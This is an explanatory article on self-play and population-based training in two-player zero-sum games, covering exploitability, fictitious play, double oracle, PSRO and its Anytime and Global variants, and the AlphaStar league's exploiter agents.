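# Diverse opponents in self-play and league training as a guard against exploitable strategies

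## Self-play, cycles and what makes a strategy exploitable

Self-play trains a game-playing agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has led to strategies beyond human expertise. Self-play is appealing largely because nobody has to supply opponents, and the opponents improve at the same pace as the learner.

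In self-play, an agent meets only the styles of play that its own training has produced, so it can become very strong and still lose to an unusual strategy it never met. One remedy is to train the agent against a population of saved or still-learning agents, and to keep those agents different from one another. Whether this works depends on what "exploitable" means, which a few ideas from game theory are enough to define.

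### Best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Chess is an example if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs, people usually call a policy a strategy. "Always play rock" is a policy, and a policy can also involve chance, such as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Game theorists call a policy that involves chance a mixed strategy.

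A best response to a fixed opponent policy is any policy that scores as high as possible against it. The best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed, and that all its equilibria give the same average payoff. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options, that payoff is zero. An equilibrium policy in such a game therefore never loses on average, whatever policy the opponent plays.

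An equilibrium strategy may not win much. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly breaks even on average against everybody, including a player who always throws rock. Equilibrium play protects against the worst case but gives up some chances to exploit weak opponents.

### Measuring exploitability

Few trained agents reach an equilibrium exactly, so researchers want to know how far off they are. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Exploitability is half the sum, over both players, of what each would gain by switching to a best response:

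$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-J(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big]+\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\big]\Big)$$

The second bracket has a minimum because the second player wants the first player's payoff to be low. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the shorter formula in Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They explain the factor of one half by interpreting exploitability as the average score of a worst-case opponent who takes each side of the game half the time. Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

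Suppose both players always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1. They tie and each scores 0, but either could gain 1 by switching to paper. Half the sum of these two gains is 1, the highest value for any pair of policies in this game.

Now let both players use rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against that mixture:

- rock earns 0 × ½ − 1 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 0
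- paper earns 1 × ½ + 0 × ¼ − 1 × ¼ = 0.25
- scissors earns −1 × ½ + 1 × ¼ + 0 × ¼ = −0.25

Paper is the best response. Each player currently scores 0 and would gain 0.25 by switching to it, so exploitability is 0.25. If both players play rock, paper and scissors equally often, every choice earns 0, so neither player can gain by switching and exploitability is 0.

If the first player always throws rock and the second always throws paper, the second wins every game and has nothing to gain by switching. The first could switch to scissors and go from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, and half of 2 is again 1. The winning policy is just as predictable as the losing one, so beating the current opponent is not evidence that a policy is hard to beat.

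Papers report exploitability in different ways, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Work on equilibrium computation often reports the sum without halving it and calls it the "duality gap". Experimenters who can only record wins and losses sometimes report the win rate of an attacker trained against the frozen agent. This is a lower bound on the win rate of a best response, which the attacker may not have found.

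### How naive self-play goes round in circles

In its simplest form, self-play trains each new policy to beat the latest one and then repeats. Start with "always rock".

1. The best response to rock is paper, which beats rock every time.
2. The best response to paper is scissors, which beats paper every time.
3. The best response to scissors is rock, which beats scissors every time.

After three rounds of training, the agent is back where it started. Its win rate against the previous version was 100% in every round, so tracking that measure alone would not have revealed the lack of progress. Exploitability stayed at 1 throughout, and the final rock player loses every game to the paper player from the first round.

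*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) traces the failure of self-play to the hidden assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor beat. This assumption holds in a transitive game, where each policy has a single level of skill and the payoff between two policies is the difference in their levels. It fails in a non-transitive game, which has cycles such as "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A".

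Self-play works very well when skill can be measured on a single scale. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that an agent learns little from an opponent it nearly always beats, because small changes to its policy barely alter the result. A copy of itself is always about the right strength to learn from. In a cyclic game, however, there is no single scale of skill along which self-play can improve the agent.

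Most real games mix transitive and cyclic elements. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a purely cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. They note that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker or the video game StarCraft. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive and StarCraft II as highly non-transitive. However, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), researchers have found violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess. Cycles did not stop self-play from making agents much better at board games, so its success there does not show that these games are free of cycles.

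The three-step loop above is more extreme than real training, since a neural network does not jump to an exact best response. But smaller steps do not by themselves prevent cycles. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy gradually towards higher reward, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play when players lack full information. Some other learning algorithms can only represent policies without randomness, and in rock-paper-scissors every such policy is maximally exploitable.

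### Fictitious play: answer the average

Fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951, escapes the loop by having each player best-respond to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, rather than just the latest move. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times, with each later run also two steps longer than the last. Paper is the best response after the first rock, and it remains so until the accumulated papers make scissors more profitable. The next run is longer because there is then a longer history to outweigh. The following table gives both players' record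 at several points.

| Steps | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Latest policy | Exploitability of latest policy | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | rock | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 / 0 | paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 / 3 / 5 | scissors | 1 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 / 12 / 16 | scissors | 1 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 / 300 / 320 | scissors | 1 | 0.022 |

In the last two columns, the average converges but the latest policy does not. At step 900 the players have just thrown scissors 59 times in a row, and anyone facing that policy alone would beat it every time with rock. The players still cycle, but more slowly, and averaging over the cycle produces a nearly even mixture.

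To play the average, as Rudolph and colleagues describe it, an agent picks one of its past policies at random before each game and uses it until the end. In larger games, the agent therefore has to keep those past policies or train another network to imitate their mixture. The theorem applies to the average, so a designer who deploys only the newest policy loses its guarantee. Fictitious play is already a population method in the sense that it relies on many past policies, although its designers were not aiming for variety.

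The guarantee is that the average approaches the set of equilibria, not necessarily a single equilibrium. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that for a class of games with a whole range of equilibria, one player's average never settles on any of them. Exploitability still goes to zero, so the restriction to zero-sum games matters more. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Lloyd Shapley's non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors, in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

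Speed is the bigger worry. In the table, a hundredfold increase in steps (from 9 to 900) cuts exploitability tenfold, so exploitability shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ steps. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang disproved this with a game that has ten actions per player and no ties after the first move, in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then constructed, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game in which exploitability falls like $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k=8$ has 76 actions per player, and a tenfold improvement in it eventually takes a hundred million times as many steps.

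These games were constructed as bad cases, and nobody has shown that Go or StarCraft resembles them. Still, a step in the matrix game takes one line of arithmetic, while a step in a large game takes an entire reinforcement-learning run. Even the $t^{-1/2}$ rate is painfully slow when each step requires that much computation, so designers have a strong reason to find a better way of choosing opponents than averaging over all past strategies.

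### Why a high rating can hide a weak policy

Most people judge players by ratings, and most rating systems descend from Elo's, designed for chess. Each player gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of games. The formula assumes transitivity because it gives each player a single number, which cannot represent a cycle. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that the ratings carry no information in rock-paper-scissors. If three players each always play a different move and meet equally often, they get equal ratings, which predict an even contest for every pair even though one side always wins.

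A rating averages results over the opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the worst possible opponent, whether or not it is in the pool. Suppose a pool has 90 players who always throw scissors and 10 who always throw paper. A newcomer who always throws rock wins 90% of its games, while one who mixes evenly breaks even on average. Any ranking by results puts the rock player far ahead, yet its exploitability is 1 and the other newcomer's is 0. (Exploitability here is for a pair in which both players use the policy in question.) Adding more scissors players improves the rock player's record without changing its policy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* describes a related problem with Elo, whose prediction errors can grow quickly as near-copies of existing agents enter the pool.

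A pool can also lack the opponent that would reveal a cycle. If it contains only rock and paper players, paper looks better than rock. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

Ding (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning* that self-play in the two-player Atari game Boxing sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner and avoided all contact. This is not a bad policy against average opponents, which may never have learned to look for the agent there. An attacker trained against the frozen agent soon learned to reach the corner and then beat the agent heavily.

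The same thesis compares ratings and attackers in the fighting game Street Fighter. One method trained two agents only against each other's current versions. Another used league training, in which several kinds of agent train together under different rules for choosing opponents. Ding rated the best agents from every method in a common pool, with separate ratings for the left and right sides of the screen.

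| | Best Elo (left / right) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Current opponent only | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

On the left, the league agent leads by 600 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. A newly trained attacker still beat it almost as often as it beat the lower-rated agent, and slightly more often on the right. These differences in attacker win rate are within the variation between training runs. The league may still have improved robustness, because attackers won at least 88% of games against the best agents from every method Ding tested, so the test could barely distinguish between agents. But the comparison does show that a high rating doesn't guarantee low exploitability. The attackers are adversarial policies, which need only beat one fixed victim and may play poorly against other opponents.

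### Two ways to get varied opponents

If an agent's own recent versions are too narrow a set of opponents, a designer can change whom the agent trains against. Zhang and colleagues organise the whole field by the rule each policy in training uses to sample opponents from the population. Naive self-play always samples the newest policy, while fictitious play samples evenly from past ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) samples according to an equilibrium of the small game that members of the population play among themselves. The league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, gave different kinds of agent different sampling rules. Under all of these rules, agents are still trained only to win, so their strategies vary only as far as different opponents require different responses.

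The other option is to add a term to the agents' objective that rewards a policy for differing from the rest of the population. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) takes this approach. The designer does not have to wait for variety to emerge from competition, but the agents now have a goal besides winning.

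## How policy-space response oracles build a population

Fictitious play keeps every past policy as an opponent and gives each the same weight, however weak it is. Roughly speaking, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead use games between the saved policies to determine which of them matter, then train the next policy against those. The method grew out of an algorithm for planning a robot's route past hidden sensors.

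### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that has to cross a mapped building where an opponent has placed sensors the robot cannot detect. The robot's strategies are routes and the opponent's are sensor placements, so the full payoff table, with a row for every possible route, is far too large to write out. But each side's problem is easy once the other side's behaviour is fixed. Given a probability for each sensor placement, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest expected cost.

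McMahan and colleagues' "double oracle" algorithm is named for its two oracles, procedures that each return a best response for one player. It starts with one arbitrary strategy per player. In each iteration, it solves the small game in which both players may use only the strategies found so far. It then finds each player's best response to that solution among all strategies of the full game and adds it to the small game. The algorithm stops when neither best response is new.

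At that point the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. The best responses already belong to the small game, where neither player can gain by deviating from the equilibrium, so neither can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game. The algorithm must stop because every earlier iteration adds at least one strategy and there are finitely many. Fictitious play has no such limit. In the 76-action game that Abernethy and colleagues built to make fictitious play very slow, double oracle needs at most 150 additions, since each player starts with one strategy and has only 75 left to add.

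A run can also stop early with a known error. The payoffs of the two best responses are upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, and half the difference between them is the exploitability of the current solution.

In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, double oracle needed between 14 and 47 iterations. For one version of the map with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds, while a linear-programming solver working on the whole problem took 8,713 seconds, partly because it was running short of memory. Double oracle was faster because it never considered most routes, such as those that lead the robot far out of its way. Finding the robot's best responses took at least 90% of the running time, and computing best responses has remained the most computationally demanding part of the method.

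### The PSRO loop

Shortest-path algorithms can't find a best response in poker or a video game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to approximate a best response. In this method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each player has a population of trained policies. The small game becomes a meta-game, in which a move is the choice of one policy from the population, and a mixed strategy in it is called a meta-strategy. PSRO starts with a single policy per player, usually one that acts at random, and repeats four steps.

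1. Play the two players' policies against each other and record the average payoff of every pairing in a table. After the first round, only the pairings that involve new policies are missing.
2. Solve the meta-game that the table defines. The result is a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability for each policy in the population.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before every training game, draw the opponent from the other player's meta-strategy and keep it frozen.
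4. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 1.

Because the opponents are frozen, the learner's environment does not change, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out step 3. The loop ends when new policies gain nothing more or, in large games, when the allotted computing time runs out.

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists what PSRO relaxes in double oracle. Payoffs are estimated from simulated games, best responses may be approximate, and the solution in step 2 need not be a Nash equilibrium. PSRO is a family of methods because the choice of solution can vary. The loop is naive self-play if the solver puts all the probability on the newest policy, fictitious play if it gives every policy equal probability, and double oracle if it uses an equilibrium of the meta-game. The equilibrium version is the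 usual choice and is generally what "PSRO" means without qualification.

An equilibrium can give some policies zero probability, so the new policy never trains against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried solvers that guarantee every policy a minimum probability. In Leduc poker, a benchmark game with a six-card deck, they came closest to equilibrium when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over the whole population.

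### Rock-paper-scissors again

If both players start with only "always rock", PSRO finds the same three policies as naive self-play, in the same order, but it keeps them.

| Population | Meta-game solution | Its exploitability | Population exploitability | Best response to the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | 1 | 1 | paper |
| rock, paper | paper | 1 | 1/3 | scissors |
| rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | 0 | nothing gains |

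In the second row, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so a player limited to these two policies has no reason to play rock. The solution is pure paper, which loses every game to scissors, so PSRO's solution is as exploitable as it was at the start.

The population has improved, though, because its policies can now be combined into a less exploitable mixture. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability $p$ and paper otherwise. An opponent who always plays paper earns $p$, and one who always plays scissors earns $(1-p)-p=1-2p$. (Rock never wins against this mixture.) The larger of the two payoffs is smallest when they are equal, at $p=1/3$. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper therefore has exploitability 1/3, the lowest possible with these two policies. The meta-game solver does not find this mixture because scissors is not yet in the table.

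Adding scissors completes the game, and both measures fall to zero. As Lanctot and colleagues note, double oracle has to add every strategy of rock-paper-scissors, because the only equilibrium uses all three. The method saves work in games whose equilibria use only a small fraction of the available strategies.

### The product is a mixture

PSRO returns the last meta-strategy and the policies it mixes. A player draws one policy from this mixture for each game, as with the average in fictitious play. The mixture can be safe even if every policy in it is easy to beat, as in the population above, where all three policies have exploitability 1.

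Deploying a single member is simpler and takes fewer resources, but it gives up some protection. Lanctot and colleagues tested how much in laser tag, a game in which players score by hitting each other with light beams. They repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired players from separate runs. Independent learners, which train only alongside each other's current policies, lost much of their combined reward in these pairings. The alternative was a parallel version of PSRO with a fixed number of levels, each trained against a mixture of the levels below.

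| Map | Independent learners | Mixture of levels | Top-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34% lost | 5.5% lost | 14.7% lost |
| Middle | 62.5% lost | 8.2% lost | 27% lost |
| Largest | 71.7% lost | 15.0% lost | 11.8% lost |

On two of the maps, the top policy alone lost roughly three times as much as the mixture, but on the largest map it did slightly better. Even alone, it was far more reliable than an independent learner, so training against a population improved individual policies too. These results provide little evidence about exploitability, because the unfamiliar opponents came from ordinary training runs and were not trained to find weaknesses, and because laser tag is not a zero-sum game.

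### Measuring the population

The last example had two numbers for the same population, 1 and 1/3. The smaller one is its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's policies can reach:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi_1,\Pi_2)=\min_{\sigma_1,\,\sigma_2}\ \text{expl}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

Here $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are the two players' populations, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ range over all mixtures of their members. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this set of mixtures the policy hull.

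They derive population exploitability from an earlier measure, relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced to compare two populations directly. Write out the payoff table $M$ between the populations and find an equilibrium $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ of the meta-game. The first population's relative performance is its average payoff there:

$$P(\Pi_1,\Pi_2)=\sigma_1^{*\top}M\,\sigma_2^{*}$$

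By the minimax theorem, the answer is the same whichever equilibrium the solver finds. But relative performance depends heavily on the other population. The population {rock, paper} scores +1 against {scissors}, because it can always play rock. It scores 0 against a copy of itself and −1/3 against {rock, paper, scissors}. Population exploitability removes this dependence by letting the opponent use every policy in the game. It is the relative performance that such an opponent would achieve, averaged over the two players.

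Population exploitability is zero exactly when the policy hull contains an equilibrium of the full game. An equilibrium in the hull has exploitability zero, so the minimum over the hull is also zero. Conversely, when the population is finite, some mixture always attains the minimum, and if that minimum is zero, the mixture is an equilibrium. Adding a policy never increases population exploitability, because all the old mixtures remain available.

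A meta-game solver can choose an exploitable mixture even when the population contains an unexploitable one. For example, a population might have one member that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and another that always plays rock. Population exploitability is zero, since the first member is an equilibrium policy by itself. But every pairing of the two ties on average, so always playing rock is also a valid solution of the meta-game, and a solver might return it. Double oracle would reveal the mistake on its next iteration by finding paper as a new best response, but a designer who stopped before then would be left with a fully exploitable player.

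### Where the method breaks down

Double oracle's guarantee assumes exact best responses, and a reinforcement-learning run may not find one. Bighashdel and colleagues note that in a finite game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver still eventually converges if each run has some chance of finding a profitable deviation. But it is hard to know when to stop. If a new policy gains nothing against the meta-strategy, either the meta-strategy is an equilibrium or the training run failed, and the payoff table does not show which.

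Computation is the more immediate limit, since every iteration contains at least one full training run. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 800,000 steps of play to train each best response in Leduc poker, and 40,000 to estimate its entries in the payoff table. Lanctot and colleagues pointed out that much of this training is repetition, because a policy that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game. Later variants train several responses in parallel or store the whole population in one neural network, so that new policies can reuse what earlier ones learned.

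Mixing whole policies also gives only coarse control over play in games with many decisions. In Lanctot and colleagues' Leduc poker experiments, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a deep-learning version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and NFSP ended up less exploitable. The researchers suggest that NFSP learned a more accurate average policy for situations deep in the game, which matter a great deal in poker, whereas PSRO randomises only once, before the first move. However, PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents.

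Exploitability can also rise from one iteration to the next. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a three-strategy example, whose numbers the following payoffs reproduce. Strategy B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. Both players begin with A, which has exploitability 1. They add B, the best response, and the new meta-game solution is pure B. Its exploitability is 2, because C beats it by 2. (McAleer and colleagues add up both players' gains without halving them, so their own figures are twice as large.)

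This jump can be arbitrarily large. If C beat B by 200, the second solution would have exploitability 200, even though some mixture of A and B would still have exploitability just below 1. A run that continues to the end will recover, but large runs usually stop when the budget runs out, and the final meta-strategy may then be more exploitable than the initial random policy.

The last problem is that the process can take an extremely large number of iterations to finish. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove this with a simple game in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$.

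Suppose double oracle has reached the number 5. The meta-game solution is to play 5, because it beats everything smaller. The best response is 6, which earns 2 points, while any larger number earns only 1. So the algorithm adds 6, then 7, and so on, one number at a time. Population exploitability does not help here, because as long as the largest number is missing, an opponent who plays it gains at least 1 against any mixture.

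The bound becomes exponential when the players spell out their numbers in binary, one digit at a time. A game with $k$ digits has $n=2^k$ strategies, but the number of states it needs is only proportional to $k$. With 30 digits, the game has about a billion strategies, and a run that starts halfway up needs around half a billion iterations. Every meta-game solution and every best response in this game is unique, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help. However, when both players can observe the full state of the game, Zhang and Sandholm's proofs rely on unlucky choices among tied best responses.

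The number game has no cycles, since the bigger number always wins. Double oracle is slow in this game because the most profitable reply to the current opponent is only a tiny step towards the policy that beats everyone. It is unknown how often real games have this structure. Zhang and Sandholm observe that in practice the algorithm tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games far too large to write out.

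### Anytime PSRO

The first repair addresses rising exploitability. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the game that the algorithm solves in step 2. For each player, the algorithm now solves a meta-game in which that player may only mix policies from the population, while the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution is the population's least exploitable mixture, so its exploitability is the population exploitability.

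In the second row of the rock-paper-scissors table, the anytime method would return one third rock and two thirds paper instead of pure paper. In the three-strategy example, it would return two thirds A and one third B, with an exploitability of 2/3 instead of 2. With exact best responses, exploitability cannot rise from one iteration to the next, because each new population includes the old one. The method is called "anytime" because a designer can stop after any iteration without getting a more exploitable mix than earlier iterations gave.

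Nobody can solve the lopsided game exactly when the opponent can use any possible neural network, so Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by adjusting both sides together. A best-response policy trains continuously against the current mixture, and after every few updates a second algorithm shifts the mixture's probabilities towards the policies that do better against that best response. This takes about as many games per iteration as ordinary PSRO. The guarantee no longer strictly holds when the best response is imperfect, but exploitability still fell almost steadily in McAleer and colleagues' experiments on Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

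The same work identifies two remaining limits. First, if an equilibrium mixes over many deterministic policies, as in a version of rock-paper-scissors with many more moves, a method that adds one deterministic policy at a time must add them all. McAleer and colleagues therefore introduced Self-Play PSRO, a variant that also adds a policy that randomises during play, and it often converged in far fewer iterations. Second, the best response to the least exploitable mixture may not be the policy that would most improve the population.

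### Global PSRO

Zhang, Yang and colleagues address this second limit. They first prove a worst-case result for solvers that use only the current payoff table, which include equilibrium solvers and the equal weighting of fictitious play. For any such solver, any starting policy and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, even if all its best responses are exact.

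The proof constructs a game for the given solver, starting with one strategy. Each step adds a strategy that is the best response to the mixture the solver currently returns, was not the best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy so far. This step can be repeated because the solver's output depends only on payoffs already in the table, so the new payoffs can be chosen to meet these conditions. The last strategy beats all the others and is therefore an equilibrium by itself, but PSRO finds it last. If the construction stalls before it has $N$ strategies, the solver keeps returning mixtures to which an existing policy is already a best response, and PSRO never converges.

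A second theorem shows that the games themselves are not hard. For any solver and any odd number $S$, there is a game of this bad kind whose equilibrium mixes $S$ strategies, and a different solver finishes it within $S+2$ iterations. With $N=100$ and $S=1$, that means three iterations instead of 99. The faster solver works only for that one game and requires payoffs from outside the table, so nobody could use it in practice, but it shows that information about the full game can greatly reduce the number of iterations. Each bad game is tailored to one solver, however, and the theorems do not imply that any natural game is bad for all solvers.

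Global PSRO tries to obtain some of this information at an affordable price. Each round has two phases.

The exploration phase produces several candidate policies instead of one. It adds random mixtures of the population to the usual meta-game equilibrium, for a total of 16 mixtures in the Leduc experiments. A single neural network takes a mixture as part of its input and learns to respond to each one. The best response usually stays the same across a region of similar mixtures, so a modest number of random samples can reach many different responses. With the population {rock, paper}, for instance, paper is the best response to any mixture with more than one third rock, and scissors is the best response to any with less.

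The selection phase estimates what the population exploitability would be with each candidate added, using the same back-and-forth procedure as Anytime PSRO, and keeps the candidate with the lowest result. In the example, adding another copy of paper would leave population exploitability at 1/3, while adding scissors would bring it to 0. The algorithm also keeps the best response it trained to make the lowest estimate, so each round adds two policies. To correct for estimates that are too low, the algorithm worsens a candidate's score if that candidate receives hardly any weight in the least exploitable mixture.

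If the candidates always include the ordinary solver's response, and ties go in its favour, Global PSRO keeps the ordinary method's guarantee of eventual convergence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also prove that for some of the bad games above, with exact best responses, the expected number of added policies is at most

$$2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}}$$

where $K$ is the number of mixtures per round and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing strategy. The bound is only as good as $c$. Take $S=1$ and $K=16$. If $c$ is 0.1, the limit is about 4.5 policies. If $c$ is 0.001 it is about 136, which for a game with 100 strategies is worse than adding all of them. Random mixtures may well become less informative as populations grow, and the theorem does not say how small $c$ is in any familiar game.

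The experiments used four kinds of game, the largest of which was 13-card Goofspiel, where two players bid for prizes with cards. Each method had the same total number of game steps, including those Global PSRO used to choose between candidates. The figures are estimates of population exploitability, averaged over four runs.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
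| PSRO with equilibrium solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best single-network variant | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO finished with about a quarter of ordinary PSRO's population exploitability and about a third of the next-best method's. After 38.4 million steps, it had already reached 0.160, lower than ordinary PSRO reached with four times as much play. It also did better in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and five-card Goofspiel. Ordinary PSRO did slightly better in Kuhn poker, as might be expected in a game so small that a few policies cover most of it.

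These estimates come from trained opponents and are noisy. Global PSRO's estimated exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, even though adding policies without removing any cannot raise a population's true exploitability. Errors of about 0.03 are too small to explain Global PSRO's lead, but large compared with its final score of 0.046.

Choosing between candidates seems to account for most of the gain. Performance fell most when Zhang, Yang and colleagues picked a candidate at random or offered only the ordinary solver's response. Global PSRO also beat a variant that rewards new policies for differing from old ones, so in these games, checking whether a policy improved the population worked better than just rewarding novelty. However, they compared Global PSRO only with other population methods, not with self-play using a plain policy-gradient algorithm.

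## The AlphaStar league and its exploiter agents

PSRO adds policies in rounds, and each round must wait for the previous round's training to finish. In the league that produced AlphaStar, all the agents trained at the same time. They also had different goals, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Main agents learned to beat all opponents. Exploiters learned to beat the main agents or to find weaknesses in the league as a whole, and the main agents then trained against them.

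### Learning from human games first

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player commands one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and sees the enemy only when it is in view of their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from around $10^{26}$ possibilities.

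Trial and error rarely finds a new strategy in such a game. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will lose more often because it does not yet know how to use them, so reinforcement learning pushes it back towards ground units.

The researchers therefore began by training a neural network for each race to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. The resulting imitation policy already ranked above 84% of human players. They also summarized the player's strategy in each recording as a build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network can take one of these summaries as input, so a single network can play many human strategies. Every agent in the league starts as a copy of the imitation policy.

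### Three kinds of agent

The league had 12 learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. From time to time, every agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a "player" for others to train against, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues gave the three kinds of agent the following rules.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
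|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it is struggling | All past players |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
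| Resets to the imitation policy | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after every save |

Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours and 4 billion about 22.

In self-play, a main agent plays the current main agents of all three races. The "forgotten" players are earlier main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong past exploiters, the 15% of games set aside for them goes to self-play. Main agents never reset, so they can build on what they have learned since training began.

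A main exploiter starts from human-like play and has about a day to learn to beat the current main agents. Early on it may lose nearly every game, which gives it little to learn from. While it wins less than 20% of the time, it plays half its games against earlier versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters do not train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter can succeed with a strategy that has obvious weaknesses. The open-source reimplementation DI-engine uses the same saving and reset rules for league exploiters.

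Put together, the rules produce a loop:

1. A main exploiter finds, say, an early attack that the main agents cannot stop, and a copy of it joins the league.
2. The main agents lose most of their games against this copy, so their matchmaking rule selects it often.
3. They learn a defence and start to win, and the copy comes up less and less.
4. Meanwhile the exploiter is back at the imitation policy. The old attack no longer works, so it has to find a different weakness.

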